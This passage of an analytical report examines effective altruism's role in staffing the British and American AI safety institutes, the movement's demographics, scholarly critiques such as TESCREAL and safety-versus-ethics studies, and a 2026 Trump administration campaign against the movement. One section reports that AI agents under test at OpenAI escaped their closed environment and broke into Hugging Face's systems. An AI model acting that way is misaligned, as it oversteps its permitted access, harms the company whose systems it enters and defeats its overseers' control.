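Hogarth put Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), on the Taskforce's advisory board. In the same report he announced a partnership with ARC Evals, the centre's project for testing models. There may have been no better partner, since ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. But the Taskforce was partnering with its own adviser's organisation, and Hogarth didn't describe how he and Christiano had handled this overlap, which deserved more explanation.

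The Taskforce generally responded to concerns about its independence by saying that it followed the same rules as the rest of government. Appointees had to comply with the department's conflict-of-interest policy and with restrictions on the jobs they could take after leaving. Those rules deal with money and future employers, but they don't stop a government from consulting too narrow a range of experts, which was the critics' main worry.

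Other choices suggest that the organisers looked beyond a closed circle and were interested in more than extinction risk. Three of the seven initial advisory board members were national security officials, and another was a family doctor. The cybersecurity company Trail of Bits was a partner, and Heidy Khlaaf led the work. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two co-founders to develop tests of AI's social effects, and Rumman Chowdhury joined that autumn as an expert on social harms.

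The same dispute continued at Sunak's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, noted complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus", but gave Sunak credit for trying to lead. A commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* recalled earlier talk that Britain was leaning too far towards the effective altruists, but thought the programme had left a lot of room for discussion. The critics had a stronger case about the agenda than about the staff. Sunak's decision to concentrate on the most advanced models largely determined which experts his officials would need.

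### Paul Christiano and the reported revolt

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same summit and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department scientific agency best known for measurement. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that Christiano was about to get a senior post there and that staff and scientists had threatened to resign.

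The objectors reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. They were also said to resent how he was appointed. One source claimed that hardly anyone had known about the appointment until that day, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had reportedly ordered it directly.

The story rests on two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge", who may not work at NIST. It doesn't say how many people threatened to leave, so the "revolt" could have involved three scientists or dozens. The complaint about process is more persuasive, because staff at a measurement agency have good reason to dislike an appointment made from above, whoever is appointed.

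Raimondo went ahead in April. Cooper (2024), in *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*, listed five appointments:

- Christiano became head of AI safety, in charge of evaluating models for national security risks.
- Adam Russell, who ran an AI division at the University of Southern California, became chief vision officer.
- Mara Quintero Campbell, from another Commerce agency, became acting chief operating officer.
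- Mark Latonero, formerly of the White House science office, took on international work.
- Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, became senior adviser. He is well known for arguing that large foundations have too much unaccountable power.

If Raimondo was packing the institute with the movement's friends, Reich was an eccentric choice.

The official reply, quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, stressed competence and called the new leaders "the best in their fields". The headline misstated Christiano's job, since the institute's director was Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House aide. The department's announcement, reproduced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, cited Christiano's doctorate in computer science and his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's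 answers to help train it. It also cited the testing project he had launched, which had since become the independent nonprofit METR.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice on narrower grounds. President Biden's executive order had given NIST specific tasks, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for them. He was partly right. Christiano had no published background in weapons, but he had more experience than almost anyone outside the AI companies at designing tests of what a model can do. An institute could find a virologist elsewhere in government far more easily than someone with that experience.

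The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described a pattern running from Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, through the executive order, to NIST's choice of Christiano, who was known for his warnings about AI. The article included a post that attributed to him a 50% chance of "doom" once AI reaches human level. There is some evidence for each step, but the article doesn't establish that anyone at RAND or Open Philanthropy had a say in the appointment. Christiano's forecasts were public, so colleagues who thought they would distort his tests knew what to look for.

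Transformer still described him as head of AI safety in July 2026, after the argument had ended and the president had revoked the order his post was meant to serve.

### A director for four days

In February, soon after the change of president, Fortune (2025) reported that planned layoffs across the government might end the US institute, because most of its staff were still on probation and therefore much easier to dismiss. Later that year the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus more on innovation.

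In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the centre's director, but he was out within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted a Commerce official who thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction while he was still being onboarded. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cited a Washington Post report that officials demanded his resignation after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

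Two months earlier the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, so the reported motive is easy to believe. That motive concerns Burns's former employer, and none of these accounts gives a tie to effective altruism as the reason.

Chris Fall replaced him. Fall had a doctorate in neuroscience, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and had spent most of his career in universities and government research. He resigned in July, after three months, and the department gave no reason. He was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head as well, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

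The centre, which the administration has since renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent leader in November. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cited two former officials who said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three unnamed senior officials would move there. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings might now be softened to please the industry. Outsiders can't easily check, because in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

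The American centre's small budget makes recruitment harder still. The Associated Press put the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer made the British budget almost six times as large. Both ratios are about right. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the British budget as roughly £66 million, or about $88 million, and Transformer's ratio is smaller because it counts half of a $10 million loan that the American centre is spending over two years. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times the staff, and that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, wants strong government testing, but the budget figures agree with those from outlets that it doesn't fund.

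### Civil servants and privately paid fellows

A government scientist who tests a model and a Horizon fellow who advises a senator may have taken the same courses, but they differ in who can hire them, pay them and be held responsible for their work.

| | British institute | American centre | Horizon fellow in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The institute | The Commerce Department, subject to the White House | Horizon first, then the congressional office |
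| Who pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Horizon's donors |
| Who directs the work | The institute's managers | The centre's managers and, informally, the White House | The office |
| Who answers for it | Ministers, to Parliament | The Commerce Secretary, to the president and Congress | The member, to voters |

The important difference is in the first row. A senator can turn down every fellow Horizon offers but can't choose someone Horizon has rejected, whereas a civil service employer can consider anyone who applies. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute had eight listings on its public job board, and at least four were open invitations to express interest, including one for research directors. Someone who has never heard of GovAI can respond to these invitations, though people with friends at the institute will have a better idea of what it wants.

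Public accountability also works more slowly than it might appear from the table. A minister can explain the institute's spending to Parliament, but few members could judge whether its biological tests are any good. And accountability to elected politicians gave the White House the power to remove Burns. A privately paid fellow would have been harder for the White House to remove.

Governments also mix the two arrangements. Gal kept his Oxford post when he joined the Taskforce, and the Collective Intelligence Project's founders came on secondment. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced a group of AI fellows who would spend a year building tools for transport, public safety and defence. Meta paid $1 million for the scheme and the Alan Turing Institute ran it. Like the companies that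 fund fellows in the Senate, Meta has an interest in how the government regulates AI. Building software to spot potholes is very different from drafting an AI bill, but the national security work is more sensitive.

### Did the networks have the experts, or favour their friends?

Suppose a government hires ten people to test AI models, and seven of them have worked at organisations that EA donors fund. If 70% of qualified candidates had that background, choosing at random from them would produce seven or more such hires about 65% of the time. If only 30% had it, that would happen about 1% of the time, and there would be good reason to suspect favouritism. Whether the seven hires suggest favouritism therefore depends on how common the background is among qualified candidates, which nobody seems to have measured.

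The limited evidence for 2023 suggests that the pool of qualified candidates was tiny and that effective altruist donors had funded much of it. Britain's department had one specialist. ARC Evals was one of the few groups outside the AI companies that had tested an advanced model for dangerous abilities before its release. The main alternative was to recruit from companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, whose staff bring a more obvious conflict of interest than a charity's. Effective altruists had a head start that didn't depend on favouritism, because they had taken the subject seriously when most universities and ministries hadn't.

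But the shortage of candidates depended on the job. Hardly anyone could test whether a model might copy itself to other computers, while many people could examine whether an automated benefits system discriminates, and most of them had no connection to effective altruism. If the movement had undue influence on staffing, it was probably earlier, when politicians were deciding which dangers an institute should study. Open Philanthropy gained some part in that discussion by funding CSET and RAND, as its staff had intended.

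Some hiring also appears to have favoured acquaintances. The Washington Examiner used government documents to show that Jason Matheny, while at the Biden White House, hired staff under a little-known law who had ties to CSET, the think tank he had founded. He presumably knew their work and thought it good. Managers in every field hire this way, and it regularly keeps out equally able people they have never met. Leung's and Christiano's appointments are harder to attribute to personal ties, because both were plainly qualified and no published record compares them with the other candidates.

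The shortage of experts seems to me the better explanation for the first technical hires, with personal contacts as a smaller one. I know of no document showing that anyone got a job at either institute because of a tie to effective altruism. Burns is the only person whose affiliation reportedly decided an appointment, and he lost the job because of it.

A shortage of qualified candidates is also becoming a weaker excuse for recruiting narrowly. GovAI alone turns away thousands of applicants a year, and companies, universities and intelligence agencies now employ many more people who can evaluate a model than they did when Rajkumar was the only one in his department. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gives the institute powers over companies, it will need to recruit more widely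 than Hogarth could in his first 11 weeks, and to publish enough about its applicants and appointments for outsiders to check whether it has done so.

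## Who the route selects, and what scholars say it leaves out

A government that recruits fairly from a narrow pool will still hire a narrow range of people. The best figures on this pool come from the EA Survey, which covers anyone in the movement who chooses to answer, including people who give to malaria charities and have no plans to work on AI. Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of AI governance fellows.

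### What the EA Survey shows

The table compares the two latest rounds. The 2022 figures for politics and sample size come from *EA Survey 2022*.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 3,567 | 2,078 |
| Men | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| Women | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| White | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Left-leaning | 76.6% | 70% |
| Right-leaning | 2.9% | 4.5% |

The average respondent in 2024 was 32 and had first got involved at about 27, well past the age of most undergraduates. Recent joiners are older than earlier ones were, so student recruitment explains only part of the intake. Almost 80% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and almost 30% had attended one in the top 25. These figures partly reflect organisers' focus on such universities.

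The survey team has also found that the share of respondents in Washington is rising, perhaps because more respondents work on policy, and that the share in the San Francisco Bay Area is lower than in the early years. Highly engaged respondents are more likely than others to plan a career in government or policy. Women were slightly more likely than men to plan such a career, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the people who go into governance are as predominantly male as the movement.

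Political balance matters more here than in most professions because some of the route's graduates work for elected politicians. A programme that picked 20 fellows at random from the 2024 respondents would get about one right-leaning fellow on average, and four in ten such cohorts would have none. Republican offices have accepted Horizon fellows, but that does not show how the fellows vote.

One reader of the 2024 results suspected that many left-wing members had quit after the movement's scandals. The survey team checked by tracking people it could identify in both years. It lost track of 77% of the left-wing respondents, compared with 73% of those on the centre left and 74% of those in the centre. Of the 228 left-wing respondents who answered again, 61 had moved to the centre left. So the change seems to come more from people describing their politics differently than from people leaving.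 The team lost track of 67 of the 79 right-leaning respondents, a higher rate, but that group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

All of these figures depend on who answers the survey. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* lists high non-response, probably at different rates in different groups, among the main obstacles to measuring the movement. If 35% of members were women and men were one and a half times as likely to respond, about 26% of respondents would be women, which is what the 2024 survey found. Rethink Priorities can't correct for this because nobody knows the movement's true composition. The survey is better evidence that the movement is mostly white and left-leaning, because those majorities are large, than that it became slightly more male between 2022 and 2024.

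### AI safety as an epistemic community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied what newcomers learn to believe and what they come to accept as evidence, which is hard to tell from demographic figures. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group of people with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

One paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads "Superintelligence", follows online forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety research in the evenings. Eventually the student notices that the people who shaped the student's decisions are also shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

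Ahmed and her colleagues identify four places where this community forms its beliefs and passes them on:

- Web forums and career advice bring people in and keep them in contact.
- Forecasts put numbers on questions such as when very powerful AI will arrive.
- Research papers turn the community's worries into technical problems.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the community considers important.

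Fellowships also fit the description, though they are not one of the four, because fellows learn the work from supervisors who already belong to the community.

Ahmed explained how the research began on *Episode 101* of Overthink, a philosophy podcast. In 2022 she and her colleagues looked at Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to find out who did AI safety work. They noticed that many recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. The recruits had read the same few books, chiefly by Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. They posted research on forums without peer review and built on one another's work very quickly, because they thought the matter was urgent.

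This picture of the community's core is recognisable, but researchers who start from one donor's grants will mostly find people connected to that donor. They may miss, for example, an academic who works on unreliable image classifiers with a government grant. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth. A comparison would have helped to show which of these habits are specific to AI safety, since economists too share a canon and circulate papers before peer review.

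The study is weakest as evidence of the community's influence on policy. Ahmed and colleagues argue that its members, now spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, will certainly keep contributing to the debate about AI. The members' jobs give them access but, as with the Horizon fellows, access alone isn't evidence that they changed a policy.

Some people close to the movement share the worry about isolation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual world avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A journal may take a year to review a paper about a model that its maker replaces in six months, which is a good reason to publish on a forum first. But it isn't a reason to skip outside review of the most important claims afterwards.

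### The TESCREAL argument

The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) make a more ambitious claim about where these beliefs came from. They trace the beliefs to seven overlapping movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want people to use technology to enhance their bodies and minds, and the next three movements have related hopes for a future transformed by machines. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the argument as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal.

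Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. There are real links, such as the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Ahmed also pointed out on the podcast that Bostrom's "Superintelligence" discusses selecting embryos for particular traits. The link is harder to see on effective altruism's charity side, which started from Singer's argument about helping distant strangers.

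Even well-documented origins would not show that an idea is wrong. Several founders of modern statistics were committed eugenicists, and researchers now use their methods to find racial bias in AI systems. Facts about Huxley don't help determine whether an AI system could escape human control, which depends on how such systems behave.

According to Gebru and Torres, racism, sexism, ableism and other attitudes that drove the eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. This claim about people today needs a different kind of evidence. Globaia's summary of their paper for general readers says that not everyone associated with the seven movements holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. This qualification is fair to individuals, but it makes the claim harder to test. A survey of attitudes or an experiment with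 matched job applications could provide evidence. The EA Survey's finding that three-quarters of respondents are white is not evidence of what they think of other people.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. One reason for doubt is that it covers both people racing to build AGI and people who want governments to ban it. Gebru and Torres reasonably answer that fear of a catastrophe can motivate people to build the technology first. Effective altruists who helped start OpenAI and Anthropic are good examples. The answer applies less well to people who spend their careers trying to slow those companies down.

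Gebru and Torres also argue that the language of "safety" helps companies avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can write safety tests, instead of attempting a machine that does everything. That recommendation doesn't depend on the history, because someone who fears extinction has an equally good reason to prefer a narrow system that engineers can test.

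### Whose harm counts as a safety problem?

The argument gained some quantitative evidence in November 2026. *Whose Safety?*, which Silva (2026) wrote with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, examines how AI safety research treats anti-Blackness. It begins with the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for all human beings. Silva and Oduro suspected that AI safety has inherited this habit, so that some people's injuries count as catastrophes and other people's as mere "bias".

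They derived three expectations from Wynter's argument and stated which findings would contradict each. They expected safety research to grow without research on racial harm growing in the same venues. They also expected safety research to rely on tests of models rather than evidence from people, and researchers to describe racial harm as bias even when a safety measure caused it.

They then used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The results matched all three expectations.

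| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Share of all accepted papers in 2020 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Share of all accepted papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Names Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

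Silva and Oduro's definition of safety explains part of this pattern. They used the narrow one in AI companies' safety policies, which centres on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Under their rules, a paper on racial bias in a language model normally counts as ethics, so few such papers could have appeared in the safety column. They acknowledge this, and they also checked the vocabulary of every abstract, regardless of category. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in safety terms.

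The most useful examples concern tools meant to make AI safer. Several of the papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, worked badly for speakers of African American English. These papers presented this as an ethics problem, so a company's safety team that reads only safety research could install a filter and never learn that it silences some of the people it should protect.

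Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their figure of 77 is a minimum, because the study doesn't count papers that discuss race only in the main text, and abstracts sometimes imply a community without naming it. They also report that two language models' classifications matched well on which papers named Black communities, but only moderately on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper.

The bigger difficulty is connecting the results to effective altruism, because the study covers conference papers from across the field and didn't record whether their authors had any tie to the movement. Automated tests are cheap and quick, which could explain why safety researchers prefer them without relying on Wynter. Most ethics papers also use them, and only 1.8% of ethics papers name Black communities. A comparison with ordinary machine learning papers would show how much of the neglect is specific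 to safety. The results are good evidence about what safety researchers publish, but they don't test the claim that the field descends from eugenics.

Corporate safety policies, which set out the model abilities that would make a company add protections or stop, are more direct evidence of practical effects. Silva and Oduro report that most of these policies cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no trigger for racial discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. A company could fairly treat discrimination differently from loss of control, because discrimination in hiring or housing is already illegal in many places, whereas no older law deals with an AI system that escapes control. But a law that punishes discrimination after the fact doesn't make anyone test for it before release.

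### Present harms and catastrophic risks

The dispute over which harms deserve attention is older than the TESCREAL label. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He said that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but the size of a problem doesn't by itself determine which problem the next researcher should work on.

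Raji's worry that talk of extinction would distract Congress from present harms is one version of what Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Among researchers, the two concerns compete for talent and money as well as attention. The opposing criticism, the scoping argument, is that ethicists' calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

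Silva and Oduro's figures partly test the distraction argument. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and kept roughly the same share of the conferences, even as safety papers multiplied. So safety research doesn't appear to have displaced ethics research there. But ethics research might have grown faster without the competition, and the figures don't cover donations or legislators' time, which are harder to expand than a conference programme.

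Roytburg and Miller examined whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped which authors had written together. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the researchers randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

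The gap between the fields is real, but some of the other results are less dramatic than they sound. Roytburg and Miller stress that a tiny elite connects the fields, because 58% of the shortest paths between them run through the top 1% of authors. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general, with a few very prolific people connected to many others. Of authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields, so many researchers already work somewhere between them.

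Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, doubt that safety research was ever mainly about extinction. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, followed by work on monitoring AI systems. They argue that presenting safety as a matter of human survival may put off researchers with other motives, mislead the public and create resistance among people who don't believe forecasts of extinction.

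Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for "robust" as well as "safe", which was bound to bring in many papers on noisy data. They also left out forums such as LessWrong, where effective altruists and rationalists publish much of their work, and they stopped searching in November 2023. Their review shows that a broad field of safety research exists, but it isn't a good guide to what a GovAI or BlueDot participant reads. Their broad definition led them to more varied work than Silva and Oduro found with a narrow one.

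Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple definition of AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This would include a study of wrongful arrests caused by face recognition. They find that the definition clashes with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. A new definition wouldn't redirect funding by itself, but it could affect who feels entitled to apply for a safety grant or fellowship.

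The fields are more likely to come together over shared problems than over how much future generations matter. Getting everyone to agree on that is probably hopeless, and a shared conference won't do it. But both groups want to know why a model made a decision and how a person can usefully supervise it. An effective altruist and a civil rights lawyer could work on an audit together without agreeing on which of its uses matters more.

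### Proposals for change

Roytburg and Miller make three proposals. They want benchmarks that check both whether a model treats different groups fairly and whether it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. They want conferences to hold joint sessions, with papers co-written by technical and social scientists and reviewed by mixed panels. And they want each field to borrow the other's methods, so that bias auditors would use safety researchers' tools for examining a model's inner workings. They haven't tested any of these proposals. Compulsory co-authorship might produce papers in which a social scientist only adds a paragraph to a study someone else designed.

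In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a written code for how safety researchers support their claims. Its eight principles include independent verification and explicit accounts of uncertainty, and it comes with a scoring guide that journals, funders and laboratories could use. Researchers could withhold dangerous or commercially secret details under set levels of disclosure. The code is meant to let outsiders check a safety claim, a more modest goal than certifying that a system is safe.

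Navaie's early evidence for the code comes from ten alignment papers, which he classified alone. Nine discussed their remaining risks or limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. If 28% of all such papers cited one, there would be only about a 4% chance of finding none in a sample of ten, so the practice is probably uncommon. But a new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to attempt. It would be fairer to look for replications two or three years after publication, and to do the same for ordinary AI papers.

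Navaie also reports an audit of eight papers that found good agreement between ratings. This suggests that people can apply the scoring guide consistently, but it doesn't show that the guide makes research more reliable. A larger study of at least 30 papers is under way. A conference could test reliability more directly by asking a randomly chosen half of its safety authors to follow the code, then having outside experts try to reproduce a sample of claims from both halves.

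Other reformers want to recruit different people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community focused on extinction raised the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. Some of the movement's own field-builders have also worried about newcomers who believe AI risk is important but have never heard a good argument against it. Recruits from law, trade unions or civil rights work would be more likely to bring such arguments, and might be less willing to accept a supervisor's view of which questions matter.

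Silva did most of the work for *Whose Safety?* as a research fellow at Black in AI Safety & Ethics. The paper is an example of a fellowship with a different intake producing research that the main safety conferences lack, though one paper isn't enough to test whether intake affects what gets researched.

Programmes could find out where their intake narrows by publishing figures for each stage. Suppose equal numbers of men and women begin an introductory course, then face four selections on the way to a job. If women pass each one at 80% of the men's rate, they will make up only 29% of those who get the job, although no single stage looks very unequal. Women might not apply, or selectors might reject them, so programmes would need to count both applications and offers. They could then try a remedy at the stage with the biggest loss. For example, they could advertise at randomly selected universities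 outside the usual list and compare the applicants with those from similar universities where they hadn't advertised.

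## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in 2026

In September 2026, senior Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism (EA) by name, a few days after the head of Anthropic had asked the AI industry to slow down. Scholars, reporters and the movement's own members had already been criticising EA for years. People applying for AI policy jobs in Washington now have to consider how employers will regard a link to EA.

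### From a hacked company to a Pentagon slogan

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Congress reacted quickly, according to The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that later investigated the episode. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited the attack, and his Republican colleague Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of a bill called the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. In late August two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page investigation of the attack.

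Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He wrote in a thread on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The thread had more than 170 million views, and 27 members of Congress reposted it. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the government and the companies to work together to limit the pace of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed it within hours.

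Two days later, President Trump rejected the idea, telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "The whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes a post in which he promised that people would soon find out whom the "Revolutionaries" behind the warnings were working for. The post didn't name effective altruism, but his officials did. A Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian."

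*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the posts as part of a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. One member of the movement pointed out that the account belonged to Michael's office, not to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. But Hegseth has himself called the philosophy "defective altruism", so the slogan was not confined to junior staff.

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, gives two reasons for the administration's hostility. Officials fear that regulation would let China catch up and that a slowdown would hurt a stock market lifted by AI shares. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons is probably a third. Hegseth has complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm" the armed forces.

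### Who wrote the memo?

On 24 September, Axios published details of a memo attacking effective altruism. The news agency AFP later called it "a White House memo", but a Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House wrote it, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Curi and Caputo, who had obtained the memo, don't name the adviser but report that it began circulating inside the White House that week.

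The difference matters to people who work in government, because a memo by White House staff might have been a first step towards an order or a review of appointments. This memo was campaign material. Its title identified it as opposition research, and its author wrote it for Trump to read.

The author claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the memo lists Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and Holden Karnofsky's wife, among the people who built the movement's network. It also covers abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but doesn't directly connect any of these to Amodei. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics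 and his focus on safety, and the midterm elections were six weeks away.

The line about shrimp stems from some effective altruists' efforts to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. They include shrimp because people kill hundreds of billions of them a year. Rethink Priorities, the organisation behind the EA Survey, has published estimates of how much different species' welfare might count. But caring about shrimp doesn't mean preferring them to families, and the movement's donors have given far more to global health than to crustacean welfare.

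ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language explainer that cites Axios, says the memo accuses effective altruism of being "globalist". In Curi and Caputo's report, however, an anonymous source close to the administration used that word to describe Amodei.

### The claim that donors manufacture the alarm

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar and still advises him, has made the most developed case against the movement. He says organisations linked to EA form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for rules that would handicap American companies. According to Formosa Deportiva's *As White House shields the AI gold rush*, an unsigned repost of a news report, he told a Politico summit in September that advocacy groups and the press had manufactured the latest warnings as political theatre, and that existing laws were largely sufficient.

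Sacks had made a similar charge against Humans First, a group that campaigns on AI safety among conservatives. He called it a "censorship power play", according to a conservative effective altruist in the group who objected in *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*. The Washington Examiner had already run a story in May on the "odd origins" of the group's campaign.

Sacks is partly right. A few donors pay for much of the research, training and advocacy on catastrophic risk, and for some of the journalism. When a think tank cites an evaluator and a reporter quotes both, readers may take the three for independent sources even when all of them depend on money from Coefficient Giving. In such cases, the reporter ought to mention the shared funder.

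But "manufactured" implies that there would be little alarm without the money, which is much harder to believe after OpenAI's own agents attacked another company. In an Ipsos poll published in March, four months before the attack, 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. Years of donor-funded advocacy may have contributed to that figure, but nobody has measured how much. Musk's endorsement of Amodei's essay is also awkward for Sacks, because Musk owns a competing AI company and doesn't need Moskovitz's grants.

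Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. As ABC Color quotes him, the revolutionaries claimed special knowledge of where history was going, AI safety advocates claim it of humanity's probable future, and both conclude that an enlightened few must restrain everyone else for their own good. This is a fair warning to anyone who wants unelected experts to run AI, but it applies much less to people asking Congress to pass a law, which is how democracies usually restrain people. Without a law, a few unelected company executives make the decisions.

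### Testing the Stanford Review's investigation

The Stanford Review was more specific, accusing effective altruists of planning the summer's push for a slowdown. It said they had used the Hugging Face attack, the open letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence through a network of donors, nonprofits and political committees. Like the Harvard Salient's later investigation of student groups, it traced people's ties and then inferred a common purpose.

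| The Review's evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR's founder has had an EA Forum account since 2014 and founded a university EA society | She was involved in the movement | Whether this affected METR's findings |
| Redwood Research and Encode AI, which supported the open letter, share donors | They depend partly on the same people | Whether any donor asked for the letter or the report |
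| One of the investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who founded METR's former parent organisation | A close personal tie | Whether the report contains any error in METR's favour |
| Anthropic ranks first or second among contributors to Obernolte and Lieu | The company has an interest in both men | Whether either bill favours Anthropic |
| The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread | He arranged publicity in advance | Whether anyone asked him to resign |

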